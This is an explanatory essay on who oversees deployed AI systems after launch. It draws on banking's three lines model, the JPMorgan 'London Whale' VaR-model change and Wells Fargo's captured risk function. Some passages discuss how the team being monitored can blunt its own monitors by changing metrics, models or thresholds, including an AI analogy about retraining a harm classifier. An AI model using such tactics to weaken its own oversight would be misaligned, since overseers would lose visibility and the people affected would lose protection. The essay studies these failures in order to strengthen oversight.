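# Why oversight of deployed AI drifts to the teams that profit from keeping it running

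## Who watches an AI system after launch, and what banks mean by lines of defence

Post-deployment oversight is the work of watching an AI system once people are using it, investigating what goes wrong, and deciding whether to change, restrict or stop it. The team that runs the product is usually the obvious candidate because it has the data and the engineers, but it also earns the revenue. One worry about AI companies is that oversight drifts toward that team, while the people who could order a stop lose influence. Banks have faced a version of this problem for much longer, and their doctrine complicates the worry because it holds that the business should own its risks, as long as somebody else checks.

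### The jobs that begin at launch

WaveNet, a speech-generating neural network from DeepMind, once helped produce Google Assistant's voice. If an update made that voice misread numbers, someone asking about a medicine could hear the wrong dose. Catching and fixing the fault would involve several jobs, all of which began the day the system went live. More than one person could plausibly do each job, and a shutdown would affect those people quite differently.

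| Job | Who could do it | What a shutdown means for them |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and complaints | An analyst in the Assistant team, or a central group that covers many products | The team's analyst loses the product the job depends on. The central analyst turns to the next product. |
| Tracking error rates | The engineers who built the voice, or a risk team with its own test recordings | The engineers lose their project and perhaps a bonus. The risk team loses very little. |
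| Approving updates | The product manager, or a review committee from outside the team | The manager misses a release target. The committee misses nothing, but takes some blame if a bad update gets through. |
| Investigating incidents | The engineers whose change caused the fault, or internal auditors | The engineers have a mistake to explain. The auditors have a finding to report. |
| Deciding to pause | The head of the product, the chief executive, or a risk officer with the power to do it | The product head loses users and revenue. The chief executive loses revenue too, but also answers for lawsuits. The risk officer loses no revenue, and loses standing if the alarm proves false. |

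In nearly every row, the person who knows the system best has the most to lose from stopping it. Outsiders have less of a conflict of interest but know less about the system. This would be true even if everyone at the company were conscientious.

Unlike the other jobs, deciding to pause also requires stop authority, the recognised power to pause, restrict or withdraw a running system. Anyone without it can only escalate, meaning pass the problem up to someone who has it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary practices from UC Berkeley, recommends that developers settle in advance who is responsible for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use.

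Many organisations seem not to have settled who should watch an AI system after launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, ranging from whether the system still works to whether it obeys the law and how it affects society, but reports no agreement on who should do it. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The workshops don't show how common this confusion is, because the organisers were collecting open questions. But the question is basic, and it came up among people who work on AI systems or study them.

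### The three lines

Banks assign oversight using the three lines model, originally called the "three lines of defence". Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used it, and it became much more popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators began recommending it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% said their organisation had adopted the model. Among financial institutions, the figure was 96%. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, which published it in 2013 and dropped "defence" from the name in 2020.

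The first line is the unit that runs a product or activity and serves its customers. It manages the risks of that activity day to day and reports through management to the chief executive. In the Assistant example, the first line consists of the people who test the voice, fix it and roll back a bad update.

Risk and compliance specialists outside the business make up the second line. They advise the business, monitor and challenge it, and in banks also set limits. A limit is the maximum allowed level of a measured risk, such as one misread number in every ten thousand. Exceeding it is a limit breach, which should trigger action even if the timing is inconvenient for the product team. These specialists typically report to a chief risk officer, who is still part of management, though regulated financial institutions often have to give that officer a direct line to the board too. Even then,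 the IIA describes second line roles as "never fully independent from management", because they contribute to management's decisions.

Internal audit is the third line and checks the work of the other two. It answers to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the head of audit without management present. Auditors keep their independence by staying out of management decisions and by declining to vouch for any activity they run or recently ran.

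Responsibility for the risk stays with the business partly because the people closest to a risk know the most about it, and because their choices create it. Also, if the risk department owned the misreading problem, the product manager could treat safety as another department's job, and the risk department would end up checking its own decisions. So the IIA insists that first-line managers remain responsible for managing risk, even where the law gives risk officers a separate route to the board.

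That rule survived the latest revision. The IIA replaced the old paper with a new text on July 8, 2026 (*Statements of Position*), and Mims (2026) finds the core structure intact in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. In Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), the research head of a risk-software firm agrees that little has changed. He complains about the statement that management "owns and manages risks", because he thinks managers care mainly about objectives and performance targets. The model therefore takes any incentive problem in the table above as given and uses the other two lines to try to contain it.

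How well the three lines model contains risk depends on who has the authority to stop a product, and the model provides less of that authority than people tend to assume. Risk specialists challenge the business, while auditors assess and, as Mims notes, take on no decision-making power. A bank may give its chief risk officer a veto, and a board can overrule a chief executive, but neither power comes from having three lines. A company could fill every role in the model and still have nobody below the chief executive and outside the business unit who can switch a product off.

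### Owned, captured or nobody's

Risk ownership means being answerable for a risk and for fixing it. Checking that someone else has fixed it is a separate job, so "the product team handles safety" can describe three quite different situations.

In one case, the design works as intended. The Assistant team owns the misreading fault and has to fix it, while a risk team elsewhere in the company sees the error data directly and can raise objections with someone who has the power to act.

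Another is capture, where the business is the only check on itself. The Assistant team still owns the fault, but everyone who reviews its work belongs to the team or depends on it. This can be hard to spot because the company may employ many people with "risk" in their job titles. Many firms have an in-business risk unit, whose staff sit in the first line and report to the head of the business. The model allows this, and such a unit may well catch problems early. The arrangement becomes capture when nobody outside the unit is also checking. The company then lacks an independent check, meaning review by people whose pay, promotion and reporting line do not depend on the system staying in use.

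There can also be a gap, meaning that nobody owns the risk. The speech researchers and the Assistant team each assume that the other tests numbers. Schuett describes this kind of misunderstanding and two other causes of a gap: the company never assigned the risk to anyone, or it assigned the risk to someone without the expertise, information or time to manage it.

It matters which of these problems a company has, because the remedies differ. Capture requires a reviewer outside the business. If the problem is a gap, adding another reviewer mostly adds another person who assumes someone else is responsible. The company needs to assign an owner instead, and the right owner is often the business, so giving the revenue-earning unit more responsibility can be an improvement.

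An organisation chart also shows little about whether oversight is independent. When a safety team moves into a product division, ownership may become clearer, or the company may lose its last independent reviewer, depending on who can still see the data and who can still order the system stopped. When a safety team moves into research or policy instead, no revenue unit gains control. The likelier danger is that the people who understand the live product's failures end up in a different part of the company from the product.

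### Schuett's map of an AI company

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, posted the first detailed proposal for applying the model to AI companies in December 2022. It places AI research and product development in the first line. At a big technology company, responsibility starts with the manager of each AI product. If AI is only one component of a product, it starts with the person who leads that component, such as the research lead for WaveNet within Google Assistant. At research labs that were then medium-sized, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, it starts with the leads of individual research projects. At both kinds of company, it ends with one senior executive, typically the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between several executives because that dilutes it.

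The second line is the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only advise, but to the first if they are responsible for making the company comply. The third line is internal audit. Big technology companies could add AI specialists to their existing audit departments, while labs would need to create a team or at least give one person the task. An ethics board could share the role if it were independent of management.

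Schuett considers technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams for the second line, and concludes that companies should arguably avoid giving them the job because, in practice, they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. If that is right, the teams that an outsider would probably expect to check a live model may never have had a formal role in doing so. Moving them around would then change oversight less than it appears to.

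*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023, revised 2024) covers only the third line. Its central argument is that a board needs an independent check on what executives tell it. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell directors what they want to hear. A head of audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how much risk there is.

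AI companies have a particular use for auditors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all committed, in published safety frameworks, to pause development or deployment if their safeguards fall short. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people applying the framework have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could sit in on the meetings where staff assess the safeguards, interview staff and read the documents to check whether the company is following the purpose of its framework as well as the formal requirements. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous, and whose manager has threatened to fire them, could also talk to the auditors.

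Schuett acknowledges that auditors could delay a release and that few people know both auditing and AI. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and auditors might have added weeks or months more. Senior management also often finds informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so Schuett wants outside auditors and testers as well. This influence looks like the most serious problem, because internal audit is the final check inside the company in the lines-of-defence model.

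In the 2022 paper, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Research on internal audit alone is somewhat better, but one of the more relevant examples is a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany. In it, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. Perceptions at a few dozen companies are weak evidence, and Schuett says the case for AI companies using the model remains theoretical.

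AI companies have been slow to adopt the three lines model. In 2022 neither the big technology companies nor the research labs appeared to use it, and as of the 2024 revision no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Schuett relied on public information, so companies may have had arrangements they did not disclose. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored five companies on whether they had an internal audit function involved in AI governance. One scored 25% and the other four scored zero. All five scored zero for a central risk function. They did better on bringing in external auditors, with scores from 10% to 75%.

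The EU published the final version of its voluntary code for general-purpose AI the same month. The code includes specific guidelines for compliance and audit structures (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Yet in December 2025, Gomez, Buick and colleagues still found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that how to organise internal assurance had received comparatively little attention.

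### What carries over from banking

Banks are worth studying mainly because outsiders have been able to examine how they work internally. After a bad enough failure, a legislature, a regulator or the bank's own board orders an inquiry, and the investigators read the emails and interview the staff. Their reports can show who raised an alarm, who received it and what that person did next. For AI companies, the public record consists largely of announcements, press reports and the accounts of people who left, which can show that a team moved but seldom whether anyone stopped listening to it.

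The comparison is weakest on measurement. A trading desk's losses come in dollars, so a risk officer can set a limit and point to the breach. Many harms from AI have no agreed unit. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained of having no reliable record of correct answers to test a live system against, and one remarked that finance has well-developed ways to find indicators of harm which other sectors still lack. Some harms spread so thinly across thousands of people that no single case stands out. A reviewer who can't name a number has a much harder time overruling a manager who can name the revenue. (Banks have this trouble too when the harm is mistreatment of customers, which does not show up in a daily profit figure.)

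A trading loss hurts the bank first, so even a purely selfish board wants to hear about it. But when a voice assistant tells a user the wrong dose, the harm may never appear in the company's accounts. Schuett observed in 2022 that risk teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with business risks, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, and were usually not much concerned with harm to society. Such a team could be competent and fully independent of the product and still not look for this kind of harm.

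## JPMorgan, 2012: the trading unit that rebuilt its own risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on trades in its Chief Investment Office, which invested roughly $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. The bank had set several limits on the unit's risk, and the traders exceeded all of them in the first three months of that year. One of those breaches ended within weeks because the unit changed how it calculated its risk, even though the traders had not shrunk the portfolio.

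Most of the detail comes from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and chats. Four former employees who played key roles in London refused interviews, so their side comes from their emails, their recordings, and the bank's notes of its own interviews.

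The losses came from credit derivatives, which work much like insurance on company debt. One side pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if a company defaults. The unit began trading them in 2006, ostensibly to protect the bank if its borrowers got into trouble, and the trades brought in more than $1 billion in 2009. In 2011 the net amount of debt the portfolio covered grew from $4 billion to $51 billion. That December the bank told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank has to hold.

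The usual way to do that is to sell risky positions. The traders instead bought more, selling insurance to offset the insurance they already held, and by the end of March the portfolio had reached $157 billion. By then they had reported $719 million in losses, which the bank later raised by $660 million because the traders had valued their own positions too generously. On March 23, Ina Drew, who ran the unit, ordered them to stop trading. Two weeks later the press identified one of them as the "London Whale" whose trades were moving the market.

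### What value at risk measures

Value at risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad but not extraordinary day. Suppose a bank takes the positions it holds today and works out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. If they would have lost more than $10 million on only five of those days, the one-day VaR at 95% confidence is about $10 million.

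Losses can exceed VaR, and VaR doesn't show by how much. In the example, the worst of the five bad days might have cost $11 million or $300 million without changing the VaR. According to *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps*, from the trade publication Risk.net, one of the bank's trading losses in late 2024 came to 262% of the modelled figure. JPMorgan's 2012 method differed slightly from the example by averaging the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, which the bank treated as roughly equivalent to 95% confidence.

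Now suppose the limit is $8 million, so a VaR of $10 million is a breach. The manager can sell positions until the VaR falls to $8 million, persuade someone to raise the limit, or adopt a model that puts the VaR of the same positions at $5 million. The new model ends the breach without changing what the bank owns, and the traders can expand their positions by 60% before they reach the limit again.

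The new model might even be better. VaR depends on assumptions that competent analysts disagree about, such as how closely different positions move together, so an outsider can't easily tell an improvement from an excuse, especially if the people proposing the change want to keep trading.

### Who checked the traders

Formally, the unit's risk staff were part of the second line. Peter Weiland, the most senior of them from 2008, originally reported to Drew, who had hired him and also supervised the top traders. In 2009, under pressure from regulators, the bank had Weiland report instead to Barry Zubrow, the bank-wide chief risk officer, with only a secondary "dotted line" to Drew. Weiland answered "Not really" when investigators asked whether the change had made a practical difference.

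Weiland saw his job as describing risk. He made sure accurate figures reached the people who made decisions, but he did not challenge trades, and he considered it Drew's job to enforce the limits. Drew could also waive or change the unit's VaR limit, even though she was responsible for its profits. She was an experienced risk manager, widely credited with a hedge that saved another bank in 1987, which may help explain why senior executives deferred to her so much.

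Until January 2012 the unit had no chief risk officer of its own, although several colleagues thought Weiland held the job. John Hogan, who had just succeeded Zubrow, then appointed Irvin Goldman on the advice of Drew and Zubrow. Goldman, Zubrow's brother-in-law, had worked for Drew as a portfolio manager and had never held a risk management role at the bank. He reported to both Drew and Hogan. The unit's risk committee met only three times in 2011 and not again until March 28, 2012, and its meetings usually included no one from outside the unit.

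JPMorgan's own task force of managers investigated the losses and agreed with the Senate subcommittee on this point. The subcommittee quotes the task force's report at length. The task force found that at least some risk managers felt more accountable to the unit's bosses than to the bank's central risk department, and that the unit had received less scrutiny than other parts of the bank because it did not deal with clients. The bank had changed the formal reporting line in 2009, but the risk staff had carried on working much like an in-business risk unit.

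### A new model arrives during a breach

JPMorgan's central model group normally developed or oversaw the bank's risk models. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the unit's traders, designed this one, though he had never designed a VaR model before. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the credit derivatives portfolio. The bank told investigators that the arrangement was somewhat unusual but did not violate its policy.

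The unit had respectable reasons to want a new model. The bank said the unit was preparing for new international capital rules. Hagan, the traders and the unit's risk staff also thought the old model exaggerated risk, and Hagan had some evidence. The bank's losses should have exceeded its VaR on about five days in every hundred, but they had not done so once in the previous year. This suggests the bank's overall VaR was too high, but it is much weaker evidence about a single portfolio that had grown more than tenfold in a year.

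The unit also wanted its models to produce lower numbers. Hagan said his instructions for two related models were to reduce the unit's risk-weighted assets. On December 22, 2011, Martin-Artajo sent Drew a plan to cut those assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing models and $2 billion from reducing positions. According to a January presentation to Drew, the cost would be $590 million if the bank insisted on its own capital model and the portfolio had to shrink, but could be as little as $100 million under the unit's model.

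Meanwhile, the unit's VaR had risen to $88 million by January 9, close to its limit of $95 million. Keith Stephan, who had designed the old model and was now the unit's chief market risk officer in London, attributed the rise to recent purchases. Martin-Artajo disputed this and pointed out that Hagan's model would give a figure of about $70 million.

On January 16 the unit exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bankwide limit of $125 million. The bankwide breach lasted four days, and notices went to Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and other top managers. Goldman asked his staff what had caused the breach and when they would fix it. Stephan recommended completing approval of the new model, by the following week if possible. Goldman then told Hogan that offsetting trades were under way but the new model was the most important remedy. Martin-Artajo forwarded this message to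 Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on" the people reviewing the model.

On January 23, risk reporting staff asked Dimon and Hogan to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, saying that the new model would probably be in place by then and would cut the unit's VaR by 44%. Both men replied, "I approve." Dimon later said that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers. Drew temporarily raised the unit's own limit to $105 million, and the traders exceeded that too within days.

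### Half the risk overnight

The bank approved the model on January 30 and applied it to trading from January 27. For January 27, the old model put the unit's VaR at $132 million and the new one put it at $66 million. Hagan said he had thought his method might produce higher figures than the old one, and he mouthed the word "wow" when investigators told him that it had cut the VaR by 50% on its first day.

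JPMorgan normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and studied any differences. Here the reviewers did only limited testing against past results and, according to the task force, never compared the two models. They noticed that the calculation relied on error-prone manual work in spreadsheets, and they asked for a plan to automate it. Nobody set a deadline, and the unit never finished the work. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the unit had sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook such flaws. The bank's federal supervisor had received emails about the new model but asked no questions at the time.

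A lower VaR should have meant a lower limit. Someone recommended cutting the unit's limit from $95 million to $70 million, which would have left the traders $4 million of room on the first day instead of $29 million. The bank kept the limit at $95 million. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once", and Goldman said he was already reviewing all of the unit's limits. That review was still unfinished at the end of March, after the traders had added another $40 billion of positions in one month.

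Hagan operated the model himself, typing data into several spreadsheets each day, often for hours. The task force later found that one formula divided the difference between an old and a new rate by their sum, when Hagan had meant to divide by their average. Because the sum is twice the average, each change came out half as large as it should have. The task force thought this had probably halved the volatility the model measured, and so lowered the VaR. The bank did not withdraw the model until May 10.

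By April 6, the unit's VaR was $68 million under the new model. Under the old one it would have been $192 million, twice the unit's limit and well above the limit for the entire bank. GlobalCapital reported in *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* that the bank gave the unit's first-quarter VaR as $67 million in its April results and did not tell investors it had changed the method. The bank later restated the figure as $129 million.

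Keeping the old model might not have prevented the losses. An official at the bank's federal supervisor told the Senate subcommittee that without the hurried approval of the new one, the traders would have had to reduce their risk. That seems a little too confident, because the bank had already raised one limit to accommodate them and might have done so again. Still, the new model made another increase unnecessary. Under the old model, Dimon would have had to approve any increase and explain to himself why a portfolio that kept losing money also kept needing higher limits.

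### The other alarms

VaR was only one of five kinds of limit or advisory that the unit used. The traders exceeded all of them.

| Measure | What it captures | When the breach began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | Loss on a bad day in ordinary markets | January 16 | The bank raised the limit, then approved a new model. |
| Spread sensitivity | Gain or loss if insurance premiums rise by a hundredth of a percentage point | January 6 | Risk staff criticised the measure and planned to replace it. The breach lasted until May. |
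| Spread widening | Gain or loss if premiums rise by 10% | March 22 | Drew stopped trading the next day, but the unit kept its positions. |
| Stop-loss advisory | Actual losses over one, five or twenty days | March 26, for the five-day advisory | The unit made no serious effort to investigate. |
| Stress test | Loss in an imagined crisis, such as an oil shock | March 29 | The breach continued through April. |

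From January 1 to April 30, the unit breached its limits and advisories more than 330 times. That period had only about 80 trading days, so the total must include many repeats of the same breach on different days, and it overstates the number of separate warnings. Still, traders, risk staff and managers routinely received the notices, and none led to a thorough review of the portfolio.

The bank's written policy required a unit in breach to start reducing its exposure immediately unless the people responsible for the limit approved an exception. Dimon and others said that in practice a limit was meant to start a conversation. There was some reason for this, since selling a large position in a hurry can be expensive. But the conversations were mainly about the limits. When Goldman told Drew about the breach of spread sensitivity in February, she replied, "I have no memory of this limit," and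 called it outdated. By April 17 the unit was more than 1,000% over the limit.

Drew's staff had a technical point. The measure assumed that all premiums moved by the same amount, whereas premiums for riskier companies usually move further. But JPMorgan's investment bank already used a version that corrected for this, and the unit produced one in April when senior executives needed figures. The bank did not introduce more detailed limits until May, and the portfolio would have breached those too.

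The stop-loss advisories used actual losses, so they should have been harder to dispute. But when the bank added up losses for the five-day advisory, it left out any day that had already breached the one-day advisory, reasoning that counting it again would be a double penalty. Both advisories were set at $70 million. If a unit lost $80 million on Monday and $10 million on each of the next four days, its total loss would be $120 million, but the bank would record a five-day loss of $40 million.

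One warning came from a model that the unit did not control. JPMorgan's central quantitative team calculated a "comprehensive risk measure", an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in an extremely bad year. The measure for the credit derivatives portfolio rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion in late February. Weiland forwarded the result to Martin-Artajo and said it looked like "garbage". He later said he meant unreliable. The head of the central team replied that his model had not changed and that a $33 billion increase in the unit's positions fully explained the latest jump.

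The eventual loss was close to the model's estimate of $6.3 billion. Some of that is probably coincidence, because the estimate described a very unlikely outcome and was not a forecast. The increase in the estimate was more informative than its level, because even an analyst who thinks a model exaggerates risk by half should worry when its output triples in seven weeks.

The unit again tried to change the method. Achilles Macris, who ran the London office, wrote, "We need to win on the methodology." In March Hagan proposed dividing positions between two capital models to produce the lowest total. Colleagues warned him not to put such proposals in email, but they helped him sort the positions. The bank eventually let him choose the initial split, on condition that positions stayed where he had put them.

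### How the bank told it

JPMorgan disputed the motive more than the facts. It told the Senate subcommittee that it had planned the VaR model for over a year and had not changed it to give traders more room to take risk. The subcommittee concluded that the model was rushed in January because the traders wanted to end the breach and get a much lower figure. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hagan had started on the underlying work months before the breach, and many people sincerely disliked the old model. But the bank called the approval "hurried", and Dimon testified to Congress that the new model had allowed the unit to take more risk.

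The bank was also fairly harsh about the unit. In July 2012, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the unit's judgment, execution and escalation as poor. The task force's final report, in January 2013, blamed Drew and Zubrow for risk management failures and assigned some responsibility to Dimon. Gandel, in *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013), called the review an "inside job" and noted that the task force described its views on Dimon as consistent with his own. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, a board committee carried out a separate review and agreed with the substance of the task force's findings. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million.

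Afterwards the unit had 260 limits. The Senate subcommittee doubted that this would help much, since managers had ignored or explained away breaches when they had only five measures to watch. The bank also kept changing its VaR model for the credit derivatives. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) counts at least four versions between January 2012 and April 2013. The bank said the last one would make the measure consistent with the one it used for similar products elsewhere, which is a good reason to change a model, and well-run banks do change their models.

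In January 2012, the unit that had breached its VaR limit also built the new model for measuring its VaR. After January 30 the unit no longer had a VaR problem, even though it held the same positions and was losing money on them. A team that controls how its risk is measured also controls what counts as a problem. Independent measurement would not have been enough, since the $6.3 billion estimate was dismissed. But the new VaR model removed the warning altogether, so no one even had to dismiss it.

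A product team that chooses the metrics and alert thresholds for its own AI model is in much the same position. If alerts for harmful answers go off too often, the team can fix the model, raise the threshold or retrain the classifier that labels answers as harmful, and it may well have a sound technical argument for changing the classifier. Unless someone outside the team runs the old and new versions side by side, a drop in alerts could mean either that the model is safer or that the team has stopped counting some of the harm.

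## Wells Fargo, to 2016: a risk officer who answered to the business

JPMorgan changed its risk staff's formal reporting line three years before its losses, but at Wells Fargo, another of the largest US banks, the senior risk officer for the branch network reported to the head of that network until 2016. By then, branch employees had spent years opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorised.

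The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by four independent directors and a law firm that interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network from 2007, declined an interview on her lawyers' advice.

### The sales model

Wells Fargo's retail business, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches. It judged them by how many products they sold and expected them to sell more every year. Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Regular reports ranked districts against each other, and some managers phoned their branches several times a day to ask about sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees caught cheating blamed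 pressure from their managers much more often than these small bonuses.

An account that nobody wanted still counted as a sale, so it also raised the baseline for the next year's targets. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts. Regional leaders complained that the targets produced junk accounts, but Tolstedt's senior team mostly took this as an attempt to bargain for lower targets.

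Tolstedt had a lot of freedom to ignore complaints. The bank's motto for its business heads was "run it like you own it", and each of them controlled their own risk and personnel staff. Senior management believed that the people closest to a risk managed it best, and that this approach had helped the bank come through the 2008 crisis fairly well. The three lines model is based on the same belief but adds an outside check, which was much weaker at the bank.

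### Two bosses, one without authority

Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's group risk officer from 2004 to August 2016, reported directly to Tolstedt. She also had a secondary reporting line, to the bank's chief operational risk officer until the autumn of 2013 and then to Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer.

Loughlin could not order the Community Bank to change anything. He could try to persuade Tolstedt, or escalate a problem to a risk committee of senior executives, the chief executive or the board. He and the head of human resources also advised the board on whether to cut pay for risk failures. In February 2015 they recommended no cuts over sales practices, which Loughlin considered a close call. A year later they recommended cutting some managers' incentive pay by 1% to 3%.

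The formal arrangement changed in 2016, when the bank moved 4,100 risk employees out of the businesses and into Loughlin's department. Group risk officers have reported to the chief risk officer since then.

Until that point Russ Anderson led a risk unit inside the business, so any outside challenge had to come from the second line. But the chief operational risk officer thought sales practices were a matter for the business and for other departments, such as personnel and legal. Nobody in Loughlin's department was responsible for them until 2015, so Wells Fargo had a captured risk unit and no independent check on it.

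But the reporting line does not explain everything. Loughlin testified that the bank's other group risk officers, who also reported to the heads of their businesses, brought him problems sooner than Russ Anderson did. His testimony appears in *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), a ruling against her by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The agency later set it aside in a settlement, so the ruling's findings are best read as one side of a dispute, and Loughlin had his own conduct to defend. He also misjudged information he did have. In December 2014, eight months after learning that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, he told the chair of the board's Risk Committee that there was a "good story" to tell about sales practices. Two months later, a report to the board lowered the risk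 rating from high to medium.

### The accounts nobody put money in

The Community Bank had designed a good warning signal itself, the "rolling funding rate", which was the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as sales targets got harder. When a fifth of new accounts stay empty or nearly empty, many customers probably never wanted them, although some may have changed their minds after opening one.

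The true decline was probably steeper, because some employees practised "simulated funding", briefly moving a customer's money, or their own, into a new account so that it counted as funded. Suspected cases peaked in early 2012. The rate then recovered and passed 95% by 2016. By then the bank had made the rate part of bankers' bonus plans, which gave them another reason to fake it. But suspected simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013 until at least mid-2015, so much of the recovery looks real.

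Many people saw the funding rate. From 2010, district managers risked losing some of their bonus if it dropped below 85%, and they and their bosses treated 85% as a minimum to clear. The head of the Arizona region told one manager to stay above 87.5% and warned about the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". Tolstedt held Arizona up as a model. Matthew Raphaelson, who set the sales goals under her, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. His team called the poor accounts "slippage". In September 2012 he assured the executives' risk committee that mismatches between products and customers were "within acceptable tolerance rates".

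Tolstedt's team saw empty accounts as a modest cost to the bank and gave too little thought to whether customers had agreed to them. One of Raphaelson's staff compared the accounts to bread makers that customers buy and never use, but those customers had at least chosen to buy them.

The directors say the funding rate, the share of new accounts that customers funded, did not reach the board until April 2015, when it was one of four components of a report card on sales quality. Tolstedt told the Risk Committee that 93% of branches had scored "Acceptable". According to the OCC, an employee could leave a quarter of new accounts unfunded and still get an acceptable score. The bankwide rate of about 77% in September 2012 would have been acceptable by that standard.

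Russ Anderson's team also searched account data for simulated funding. The OCC found that from July 2014 the team flagged only employees above the 99.99th percentile for suspicious activity, or about four people a month. In April 2015 it lowered the threshold to the 99.95th percentile, which flagged about 18. A percentile threshold flags roughly the same number of people however common the misconduct is. A company that reviewed only the worst 0.01% of a chatbot's conversations would have the same problem. Loughlin testified that he first heard about the thresholds in April 2015 and found the idea "troubling".

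### How 1,200 dismissals became 230

The number of people the bank dismissed for sales misconduct was harder to explain away, and the full board did not learn it until almost three years after the chief executive did.

| Date | Who received the figure | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | John Stumpf, the chief executive, and Tolstedt | About 1,000, or 1% of Community Bank staff | Dismissals in a year |
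| April 2014 | The executives' risk committee | About 1,000 | Dismissals in 2013 |
| May 2015 | The board's Risk Committee | 230 | Dismissals from one investigation, which began in Southern California |
| May 2016 | The board's audit committee | 1,327 and 960 | Dismissals and resignations in 2014 and 2015 |
| September 2016 | The whole board | About 5,300 | Dismissals from January 2011 to March 2016 |

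Stumpf asked for the figure after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the bank's sales practices, and he was pleased with it. He reasoned that if the bank was firing 1% of its staff, then 99% were behaving well. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. Neither seems to have considered that the figure included only the people the bank had caught.

Some executives did react when the risk committee heard the figure in April 2014. Loughlin was surprised and concerned, and the head of human resources objected so strongly that Tolstedt phoned her afterwards and accused her of bullying.

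In May 2015 the Los Angeles city attorney sued Wells Fargo, and the board's Risk Committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed. Stumpf told the staff preparing the presentation to include the number. A draft gave the 1% figure, but a lawyer asked what it was based on, and it was removed during a conference call. Everyone on the call whom investigators interviewed said they could not remember why. Wells Fargo's directors concluded from emails that Russ Anderson had most likely argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the figure was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended the figure and had counted 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The committee was instead told that 230 people had been dismissed, and its members came away thinking the problem was mostly confined to Southern California.

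This was part of a pattern. In 2012 Russ Anderson complained that the head of corporate security was making sales misconduct sound "so much worse than it is" in a report to the audit committee. In 2014 she preferred to describe the current state of the problem aloud rather than on slides, because regulators would read the slides. Tolstedt told a regional head who had confided in Loughlin to stop talking to him. The directors thought the two women probably wanted the freedom to fix the problem on their own terms and weren't trying to encourage misconduct. That seems to me a plausible motive for most filtering of bad news. It also makes the filtering harder to prevent, because people who believe they are already dealing with a problem can easily persuade themselves that an alarming number would mislead.

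Other departments failed to pursue warnings even when the Community Bank did not interfere. In 2004 an internal investigator from a unit independent of the businesses wrote that employees felt unable to meet their goals without cheating, and recommended reducing or abolishing the goals. The chief auditor and several others received the report, but a memo to Tolstedt later that year omitted its content. The auditors rated the Community Bank's controls effective because the bank was catching and firing wrongdoers. When they reviewed its bonus plans in 2012, they mainly read the plan documents and did not interview bankers. They considered it the business's job to find the cause of the misconduct.

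### The directors' own part

One objection to this account is that the board was investigating itself. Enrique Hernandez, one of the four directors in charge of the inquiry, had chaired the Risk Committee throughout the events. The four faulted the board for centralising risk management too late, accepting vague plans from management and not pushing Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. All three criticisms imply that the board had the right idea but acted on it too slowly.

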